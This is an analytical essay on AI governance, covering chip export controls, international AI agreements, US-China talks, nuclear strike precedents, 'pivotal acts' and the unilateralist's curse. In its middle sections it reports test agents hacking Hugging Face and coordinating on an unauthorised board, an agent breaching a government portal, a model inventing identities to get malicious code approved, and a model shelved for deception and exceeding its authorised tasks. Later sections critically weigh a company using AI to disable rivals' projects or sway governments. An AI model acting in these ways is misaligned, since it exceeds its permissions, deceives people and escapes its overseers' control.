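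Z.ai was already behind schedule before the rule took effect. One source blamed this partly on American companies' improved safeguards against distillation, the practice of training a model on a better model's answers. These safeguards needed no new law. On 23 November, Z.ai released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. Both the delay and the smaller model are consistent with controls that slow Chinese developers by months without stopping them.

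### Leaks, reversals and home-grown chips

A single government can impose an export control within days, and its next president can abandon it just as quickly. The Trump administration decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule four months after BIS issued it, although it did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. American policy on chip exports to China has also changed direction several times. CoCom's controls were harder to loosen because any member could object to an exception, though the members that wanted more trade usually got it eventually. The Japanese and Dutch controls are also somewhat durable, since a change in American policy does not repeal them.

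Controls also give the target country a reason to build its own supply. A Chinese chip maker can compete better with Nvidia if its customers cannot buy Nvidia's best products, or fear losing access later. Anthropic replies that China's large programmes to build a chip industry began years before the controls, and that Chinese factories still cannot make enough advanced chips or the fast memory those chips need. Chhabra adds that the Chinese government wants to be self-sufficient whatever Washington sells. These replies are persuasive for the next few years, but less so for a policy that has to last for decades, because China would eventually stop needing American chips.

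The usefulness of controls therefore depends on the length of the window. If the dangerous period comes in 2027 or 2028, a measure that takes effect in days and widens the gap by a few months is very valuable, and a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s would come too late to matter. If governments have to prevent the spread of dangerous AI for 20 years, controls alone would probably fail. Imported chips would matter less every year, and Washington would have lost much of its leverage over what China does with AI.

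Chip controls also don't slow the leader's American rivals, which have ample chips. Slowing them would take domestic rules. American controls also can't oblige China to keep its own models from third countries. That would take something closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the United States and the Soviet Union joined at the height of their arms race because neither wanted other countries to have the bomb. China's draft list suggests that Beijing has begun to worry about where its models go, but Washington is moving the other way. Its November 2026 rule deleted the export category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model parameters.

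## How quickly governments have agreed on AI since 2023

A supplier group for AI models would need China's consent, and so would any limit on training that covers Chinese companies. Governments have been negotiating about AI since 2023, and those talks are more direct evidence of how fast they can agree on it than talks about nuclear or chemical weapons. The table measures the time from an official announcement, a public call or the first formal work to when governments adopted a text, held the planned meeting or put duties into effect.

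| Step | Start | End | Time | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit | Jun 2023, Britain announces it | Nov 2023 | 5 months | nothing |
| Seoul summit | Nov 2023, planned at Bletchley | May 2024 | 7 months | nothing by law; 16 companies make safety promises |
| Paris summit | Nov 2023, planned at Bletchley | Feb 2025 | 15 months | nothing |
| New Delhi summit | Feb 2025, India named as host | Feb 2026 | 12 months | nothing |
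| Council of Europe convention | Apr 2022, drafting committee first meets | Sep 2024, opens for signature | 2.4 years | once in force, parties must protect human rights when public bodies use AI |
| EU AI Act | Apr 2021, proposal | Aug 2025, duties for general-purpose models begin | 4.3 years | developers must document models; those with the most capable must also test them and report serious incidents |
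| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Sep 2024, all members agree to create them | Jul 2026, first Dialogue | 1.8 years | nothing |
| Call for AI red lines | Sep 2025 | no agreement by 5 Dec 2026 | 14 months so far | nothing |
| Autonomous-weapons talks | Nov 2013, states agree to discuss them | Nov 2026, mandate to draft rules | 13 years | nothing yet |
| US–China incident channel | May 2026, leaders agree to hold talks | Sep 2026, leaders agree to set up a channel | 4 months | warning each other of serious incidents, on terms not yet public |

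Only the EU law puts enforceable duties on the companies that build the most capable models. It also took longer than anything else in the table except the autonomous-weapons talks.

### The summits

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to keep meeting and backed a scientific review of the risks, but did not agree to any limits on AI.

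At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The promises were voluntary, and each company chose its own level. Governments at Seoul said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risk in time for the next summit, in Paris.

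The Paris declaration of February 2025 contained no such thresholds. The hosts had widened the agenda to jobs, investment and public services, but the United States and Britain still declined to sign. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration. The summits had gained signatories but focused less on the danger that had prompted the first one.

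### Two texts with legal force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, wrote the first international treaty on AI. Its drafting committee began work in April 2022, and the treaty opened for signature in September 2024. That is a little faster than the median of 2.8 years from first talks to signature among the 11 older agreements. The United States, Britain and the European Union all signed on the first day.

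The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it. It was still not in force at the end of 2025. Once in force, it would still do little about the spread of AI. It deals mainly with how public authorities use AI and lets each country decide how to handle private companies. It leaves out national defence and most research on unreleased systems, and China took no part in drafting it.

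The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act focused on uses such as hiring and policing and had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added some after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they settled the main terms in December 2023. The rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Europe therefore agreed on a response about a year after ChatGPT's release, but took 32 months to put duties on developers and 44 to be able to fine them.

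The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act still allows such training, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training runs a tenth of that size. These requirements also apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, though their governments never agreed to the Act. The duties may not apply to a company that builds a dangerous model and uses it only for its own research.

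The EU has also postponed the law's duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and industry had complained about the cost. The postponement did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, but it shows that a law can be delayed after it enters into force as well as before.

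### The United Nations, red lines and weapons

The UN has steadily expanded its discussions of AI. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces the process from an advisory body in 2023 to a compact that all 193 member states adopted in 2024. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue for governments to discuss it. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, and the panel presented its first report.

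Neither body can make rules. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to create both, told Stokel-Walker that governments can next review the bodies' powers in 2027 or 2028. Member states could propose a resolution before then, but General Assembly resolutions on AI are not binding. Nighat Dad, a former member of the panel, said the power to slow or stop AI lay with a few companies and the governments that host them.

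In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable red lines, meaning things that nobody may build AI to do or use it for. As of 5 December 2026 there was no such agreement, and governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. A year after the call, Amodei was still suggesting to the Security Council a small first step, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

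The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, have the worst record. In November 2013 the parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed to discuss them. They spent the next 13 years on expert meetings, definitions and a list of principles. On 21 November 2026 they told experts to draft rules within two years but left open whether the rules would be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any party can hold up the rest, and the United States and Russia both resisted a binding text. Armies also want these weapons. A worldwide treaty on advanced AI would face both obstacles, though a deal between Washington and Beijing would avoid the problem of worldwide consensus.

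### The warnings of 2026

Most of this record dates from before AI had frightened many people in power. Supporters of a treaty say a trigger event would lead governments to agree faster, and several such events happened in 2026.

The first was Claude Mythos Preview in April. Its skill at cyberattacks raised concern at high levels in the US and China, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). After President Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese spokesman said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

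The United States and China had already tried government talks about AI. According to Fudan University, that effort began in November 2023, when Xi and President Biden agreed to hold them. Officials met in Geneva six months later, in May 2024. In November 2024 the White House announced that the two presidents had affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but no second round of the AI talks followed. By 11 July 2026 the new effort looked similar, and Chow found that the governments had announced few details. One former American diplomat argued that talks were worth having if only because they would show Washington what China was doing. Governments with that motive can easily agree to meet, since neither side has to give anything up.

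The second warning was already under way. Between late June and mid-July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August.

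Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) summarised findings that about 700 agents had attacked the company directly over six days, not the one or two described in earlier accounts. Some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while looking for a way past a common test of hacking ability, and nobody had told them to attack a real company.

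Other incidents added to the alarm. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government portal in June. It also mentions an Anthropic model that invented identities during a British security test and contacted real people to get malicious code approved. In September, a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, and Amodei called for companies to pace frontier AI development.

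At first the US and Chinese governments each treated the warnings as a trick by the other side. Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Chinese officials and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. A warning event makes governments more willing to act only if they believe the warning, and governments in a race have reason to suspect that the alarm is meant to slow them down.

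### The UN debate

World leaders gathered in New York a few days later. On Monday 21 September the UN's scientific panel said that safeguards were "unravelling", citing the Hugging Face hack. The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. This chronology comes from Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. On Tuesday the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

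On Wednesday, Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, spoke to the Security Council. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed small agreements every country could accept, then ways for governments to check that others keep their promises, then a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

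Delangue took a different lesson from the attack on his company. He thought the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. When his staff tried to defend themselves with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked them, and they turned to an open Chinese one. Pakistan warned the Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny technology to others. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. The hack had convinced nearly everyone in the room that something should be done, but they had not agreed whether to restrict powerful models or spread them more widely.

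### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

The two most important governments, the United States and China, were meanwhile holding separate talks. On 21 September Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that they had discussed AI during trade consultations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry later called this the first dialogue.

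Nothing Trump said in public suggested that a deal was close. On the morning of 24 September, just before he met Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Hours later Xi, standing beside him, said that AI must always remain under human control.

The White House published its text of the agreement late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its own on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both. In each text, the two countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but the American text uses the term "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the Chinese text uses "AI". The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American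 text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

The U.S. and Chinese texts match almost word for word, so negotiators had evidently agreed on the wording. They differ only in what they call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House claimed the two sides had agreed on "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept "AI".

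Both texts leave out how the channel would work. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. Nearly eight weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. By contrast, the 1963 hotline agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union had an annex that specified the cable route and the equipment.

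In the Hugging Face hack, the victim was a private company and the attackers belonged to another, so it is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing. If Washington had sent a warning in mid-July, it might have reported only one or two agents. The true number came out six weeks later, after investigators had worked inside OpenAI. A government can pass on only what its companies know and tell it, so an incident channel depends on domestic reporting rules.

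### The accounts of Shenzhen

On 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would go beyond reporting accidents and would be useful groundwork for common standards.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day a new American rule on Chinese companies' remote use of chips took effect. The accounts of what they agreed on AI do not match:

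- Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, has Xi saying that the countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It records an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations in general, but none on AI.
- Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).
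- BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish such guardrails, without saying what they were.
- Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, as told in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

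Bessent himself gave two versions of the understanding: that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second is much narrower, because it would allow an autonomous drone to choose its targets once a general had ordered the operation. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It may be a sincere shared view, but it is too vague for either government to violate.

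### Whether the warnings made governments faster

A hopeful reading of 2026 is that the leading powers can move quickly once they are worried. They went from agreeing to talk to agreeing on a crisis channel in about four months. The previous effort took six months to reach its first meeting, and the Soviet–American hotline agreement came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The powers also agreed on the AI channel about ten weeks after the Hugging Face hack, half the time governments took to adopt the accident notification convention after Chernobyl. These comparisons make the AI agreement look somewhat faster than it was, because the hotline agreement and the convention were finished texts, but in the September statements the powers only promised to set up a channel.

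It is hard to tell how much the warnings contributed. The agreement to talk came before the hack, so the hack cannot explain it. Trump and Xi had also arranged to meet several times in 2026 and would need something to announce. Asia Times dates the first report of plans for an AI dialogue to 21 July, when outsiders still thought the attack was small, and lists intellectual property protection alongside safety on the expected agenda. But in September the United States proposed warnings about incidents, as might be expected after its officials had spent the summer reading about one. The warnings probably affected what the leaders agreed on more than when they agreed.

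On the other reading, the speed is irrelevant because nothing the governments agreed limits AI development. No company in either country has to train a smaller model, wait before using one or let a foreign inspector in. On METR's trend, the length of task that AI could complete would have more than doubled in the four months between the two summits. Governments were quick to promise each other warnings, as they were after Chernobyl. This suggests that a frightening event speeds up agreements that demand little of them. Whether it would also speed up an agreement to limit AI development is untested, since neither government has yet publicly proposed limits to the other.

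The channel could still help with a later agreement. Secure contact between senior officials is an early step in MIRI's staged route, so Washington and Beijing have done part of the preparation. But they have also tied the channel to trade. Bessent runs the AI talks alongside the tariff talks, so a quarrel over one could stop the other. American concern about the supply of rare earths shows how readily each side uses the other's needs as leverage.

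Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If a follower could have a dangerous system by June 2028, talks on an agreement that takes 18 months to negotiate would have to start around the time of that meeting. The agenda AsiaOne lists for the meeting is tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

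## Whether unilateral action would be quicker and would last

An AI treaty could easily come too late, but that is a reason to act alone only if acting alone is quicker and its effects last. A company planning a pivotal act needs an AI strong enough to carry it out, good reason to trust that AI, secrecy until the act begins, and a way to survive the response. If the company had a 50 per cent chance of meeting each condition, independent of the others, it would have about a 6 per cent chance of meeting all four.

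### Preparing a pivotal act

No company has shown that it has an AI able to stop every rival project. Even a company that had one would need time to turn the AI's plans into working machines. A critic who had built hardware and software made this point in the comments on Critch's essay, and estimated that finding a solution had usually been less than 1 per cent of the work. The first version of a new machine seldom works, and electronic parts normally take 12 to 15 weeks to arrive. Some took a year during the chip shortage after the pandemic. In Gan's main scenario, the nearest rival needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, so waiting for one normal delivery would use up about a quarter of that time.

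One reply was that the AI might design tiny machines that copy themselves from common materials, as living cells do. The company would then have to build only the first one, but it would have to use today's laboratories, and nobody knows how long that would take.

A cyberattack needs no new factories, but it has to reach every rival project, and some may run on networks not connected to the internet. Companies also keep backups at other sites and spare machines in storage, so an attack that wiped their disks might delay them by only weeks.

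### Whether the developers trust their own models

The company would also have to be confident that its AI would do the job and then stop. The evidence from late 2026 is discouraging. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. A pivotal act depends on that kind of restraint. OpenAI did find the problem in testing, though, and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

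On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. These are opinions rather than measurements. A model can be unsafe to release merely because customers might misuse it, but a model that is hard to control in tests is a problem for its makers too.

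A pivotal act would require more trust than a product release does, because a company could not withdraw an AI that was already disabling computers around the world. After a release, it can watch how customers use the model, correct its faults and withdraw it if necessary.

The Axios report also suggests that secrecy would be difficult, since a journalist had learned the state of the companies' unreleased models. Anthropic would have to hide any such plan from its outside evaluators as well. A government that learned of the plan could seize the company's data centres before the company acted.

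In the discussion under Critch's essay, the blogger Scott Alexander agreed that founding a company to carry out a pivotal act was not necessarily a good idea, but thought a developer that found itself able to carry one out should perhaps do so. The developer's success would be evidence that others were close behind and that regulation had failed to stop anyone. Acting only in that situation avoids years of planning that would arouse suspicion, but the developer would have to improvise the act and judge whether its AI was safe in whatever time remained.

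### The day after

Another participant asked what the company would do once it had melted the world's GPUs. Every government would regard it as an enemy. Unless it could defend itself against their armed forces, they would destroy it, rebuild the chip factories and carry on in a more hostile world. If the factories survived, they could produce the first replacements in about 14 to 24 weeks, the time it takes to make a chip, though replacing the whole stock would take much longer. Destroying the factories too would gain more time, since a new one usually takes several years to build, but it would wreck the supply of chips for many other products.

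The company would therefore have to keep blocking new chips or new projects, and it would need something close to the power to govern the world to do that against the will of governments. The objector doubted that this was any easier than persuading governments to act.

A defender of pivotal acts agreed, but suggested that military power might still be unnecessary, because an AI could win governments over with propaganda or build machines that kept destroying GPUs and were very hard to eradicate. He offered these as illustrations, not realistic plans. The objector replied that propaganda on that scale would amount to taking over the governments, and that engineers would find a way to build processors the machines did not recognise as GPUs.

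In a separate discussion of AI regulation, a commenter suggested that a developer with a trustworthy AI could, instead of attacking, use it to build industry in space until no later AI could catch up. This would violate no country's sovereignty, though it might breach the Outer Space Treaty. But the commenter acknowledged that such rapid growth could give the developer the power to disarm nuclear rivals, so those rivals would have a strong reason to stop it early. AI might also become dangerous well before it could build an industry in space.

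Any of these acts would have to keep working for as long as somebody could build a dangerous AI. A participant in that discussion argued that a permanently reliable ban would need an authority more stable than any state so far, and that this authority could use its surveillance powers against dissidents. The objection also applies to a permanent treaty, but members can leave a treaty, and citizens can replace at least some of their governments. A company whose AI had just overpowered every army would be accountable to nobody, and the world would have to rely on its promise to hand power back.

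### How long states have taken to prepare

States have tried to stop several nuclear programmes by force, and the attacks themselves were quick. Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981 lasted less than two minutes, and the first American and Israeli campaign against Iran's nuclear sites, in June 2025, lasted 12 days.

The preparations took much longer. Israeli agents damaged the cores of the Iraqi reactors at a French factory in April 1979, more than two years before the raid. Programmers were working on the Stuxnet worm by 2005, about four years before it did most of its damage. American specialists began to study Fordow, Iran's most deeply buried enrichment plant, in 2009, and American aircraft bombed it 16 years later. The attackers spent part of this time hoping that diplomacy would work, so a state in a hurry could probably have moved faster. Still, these periods are not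 obviously shorter than the 2.8 years the median arms-control agreement took from first talks to signature.

### Osirak

Supporters of preventive attacks often cite Israel's raid on Osirak as a success. Israel lost no pilots, the larger of the two reactors never operated, and Iraq had no bomb when it went to war with the United States in 1991. Reiter (2005) argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that the raid caused no substantial delay. The reactor was poorly designed for making plutonium, and French technicians worked there all the time. To collect enough plutonium for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move radioactive fuel rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times without being caught.

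After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back a leading physicist he had imprisoned and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins while the new work went on elsewhere.

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and reaches a more mixed conclusion. It describes Iraq's effort before the attack as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). The attack strengthened Iraq's resolve and set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Ten years after the raid, Iraq was almost able to make a bomb.

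The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes a classified assessment by the US State Department's intelligence branch, which thought the setback to Iraq's nuclear program would be temporary and the raid might do more harm than good.

Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argues that the delay was just long enough for the 1991 war and the inspections that followed to end the programme. Reiter replies that Iraq still had so many problems designing a weapon that it would probably not have had one by 1991 anyway. Even on Pollack's account, the raid worked only because a much larger war and international inspections later ended the programme.

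### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while showing operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 machines. Iran replaced them, and its output of enriched uranium rose during 2010. Officials in the Obama administration nevertheless estimated that the operation had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, perhaps because they counted the expansion Iran would otherwise have achieved.

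The worm did its damage without starting a war, which is the main reason sabotage appeals to people who want to use it to deter AI projects. But its programmers knew exactly which equipment they were attacking. A pivotal act by cyberattack would have to succeed against many different systems, and destroying a tenth of the world's AI chips would not stop anyone.

### The strikes on Iran

The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported in May 2026 that American intelligence agencies had estimated before the strikes that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards raised the estimate to nine months to a year. Two months of a second, much larger war, which began on 28 February 2026, did not change that estimate.

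This does not prove that more bombing would have been useless, because in 2026 the United States aimed mostly at Iran's leaders, conventional forces and arms factories. But some analysts told Slattery and colleagues that few major nuclear targets remained that aircraft could destroy easily and safely. Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for ten bombs if enriched further, and much of it was probably deep underground. *What is Pickaxe Mountain?* (Vujanovic, 2026) describes another underground site that American bunker-busting bombs may not be able to reach.

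The attacks also ended most inspections. The IAEA had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that Iran refused to discuss a return to monitoring while the United States was threatening further attacks. A week later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

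The second war also hurt the rest of the world. Iran severely restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The two sides had a preliminary peace deal by mid-June, according to *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026), but the United States was bombing again in July. American intelligence analysts then thought the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position (*US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position*, Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported that by late August the war was draining American military stocks and political support, and the nuclear programme remained unresolved.

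Estimates of how much time the attacks gained vary widely. The highest estimate for Iran comes from *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026), an analysis by an Israeli commentator.

| Attack | Low estimate of the delay | High estimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | none, and possibly an acceleration (Reiter) | 15 years (Ehud Barak, former Israeli prime minister) |
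| Stuxnet, around 2009–10 | little, since output kept rising | 2 years (Obama administration officials) |
| Iran, June 2025 | a few months (early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency) | 2 years (Pentagon spokesman) |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 together | about 6 months (US intelligence) | 5 years (Ben-Yishai) |

Part of the disagreement about Iran probably comes from measuring different things. The American intelligence figure is the time Iran would need to build one bomb if it decided to. Rebuilding the whole enrichment industry would take longer.

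### What the attacks suggest about AI

In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the result of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A state that has barely started may give up, because rebuilding costs too much and suppliers are hard to find. Syria, for example, is not known to have built another reactor after Israel destroyed a suspected one there in 2007. But a state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and the attack gives it a new reason to hurry.

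A small AI developer that depends on smuggled chips resembles Syria. China's leading laboratories are much closer to the other extreme, because they have thousands of skilled researchers and a domestic chip industry. China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq, Syria and Iran did not. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War but decided against it.

A data centre is easier to find than a store of uranium, and its chips are expensive to replace. But a finished model is easier to protect than uranium, because its owner can copy the parameters to another site before an attack. An attacker would therefore have to know when training would end and strike before then.

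Even a six-month delay could be valuable, for example if governments needed 18 months to finish an agreement and had only 12. But they would need the cooperation of the country they had just bombed. If it reacted as Iran did, it would hide its work and refuse to let inspectors in, which would make an agreement harder to reach.

### The unilateralist's curse

So far the discussion has assumed that whoever acts is right to do so. As more companies and states become able to act alone, it becomes more likely that one of them will do so by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model every actor wants what is best for everyone, but each estimates the value of an act with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the act would in fact do harm,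 and each of *n* actors has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging it good. The chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If five actors each have an independent 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 41 per cent. For the three American companies that now alternate in the lead, it would be 27 per cent. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless, because whoever is most optimistic about the act decides whether it happens.

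Bostrom and colleagues give a possible example from 1939. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the American-led Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. An AI developer that believes a dangerous rival is months away could make the same mistake.

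The figures of 27 and 41 per cent assume that each company errs independently. People at the leading AI companies read the same research and often move from one company to another, so their mistakes probably overlap. Such overlap makes it less likely that at least one company will act wrongly, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

The same formula describes treaties that every party must ratify, but in this case one pessimist can block something good. If five governments each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a useful treaty, it fails 41 per cent of the time. The 1996 ban on all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries, and on the same assumption it would fail 99 per cent of the time. Requiring unanimity therefore makes agreements too likely to fail, just as letting any one party act alone makes unilateral acts too likely to happen.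 This is an argument for MIRI's plan to begin with only two governments, since a treaty between them would fail 19 per cent of the time.

History gives some reason to doubt that the curse does much harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from dissidents who defied their contemporaries, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this concession as evidence against them. One of these dissidents, in their own example, is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have objected. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. Society could also recover from most of the dissidents' mistakes, but it might not recover from a failed pivotal act, such as an attempt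 to disable every AI project.

### The remedy and its limits

"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity", under which each actor becomes less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. Actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. They can also discount their own judgement by asking what they should believe if they were the only one in favour. Or they can keep their opinion but leave the decision to a law, a vote or another procedure the group accepts. In 1974 American biologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. They settled on guidelines at a conference the following February.

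Discounting one's own judgement prevents surprisingly few beneficial acts. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, four actors should each go ahead only if the act appears better than doing nothing by at least one standard deviation of the error in their estimates. If the act is actually harmful by that amount, the rule cuts the chance that somebody acts from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. If it is beneficial by the same amount, the chance falls only from nearly 100 per cent to 94 per cent. These figures depend on four actors being able to act. If only one can, excessive caution could mean that nobody does.

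Consultation is harder when time is short, and it may defeat the purpose. A company that asked its rivals whether it should disable their computers would be warning them to protect themselves. Obeying national law is not a sufficient check either, because the government most optimistic about the act could still allow it. For cases like these, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an actor imagine a vote, which takes no time and does not reveal the plan, and go ahead only if it expects a majority to agree.

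The result would depend on who voted. A vote among developers able to use such an AI would exclude those that thought it too dangerous to build, so the voters would be unusually favourable to the idea. A vote among everyone the act affected would avoid that bias, but a company would have to guess what billions of people would think of a plan they had never heard of.

The unilateralist's curse does not rule out that if waiting would be fatal, an act with a reasonable chance of success would be better than doing nothing, and a majority that voted to wait would be wrong. But the most alarmed actor is also likely to misjudge whether waiting would be fatal. If a developer believes it would be, but others with the same evidence and the same power choose to wait, the developer should want stronger proof than its own estimate before it acts.

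## Whether belief in a short window makes it shorter

A developer that overestimates the danger from its rivals can do harm without attempting a pivotal act, by working faster and testing less. If its rivals notice and do the same, they may become as dangerous as it feared.

### How the belief could fulfil itself

Suppose the leading developer thinks a careless rival is a year behind. It buys more chips, hires more people and cuts the time it had set aside for safety tests. The rival sees the orders and the earlier releases, concludes that the leader expects something decisive soon, and speeds up too. Both now have less time for safety work and more reason to hide their progress. Talks between governments also suffer, because anyone who expects the race to end within a year will see little point in a limit that takes three years to negotiate.

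If the leader works faster, the first dangerous system arrives sooner, and governments have less time to negotiate before the window opens. Whether the window itself shrinks or grows depends on how much the follower speeds up. For example, if a leader 12 months from a dangerous capability doubles its pace, a follower 18 months away has to work more than 50 per cent faster to shorten the window.

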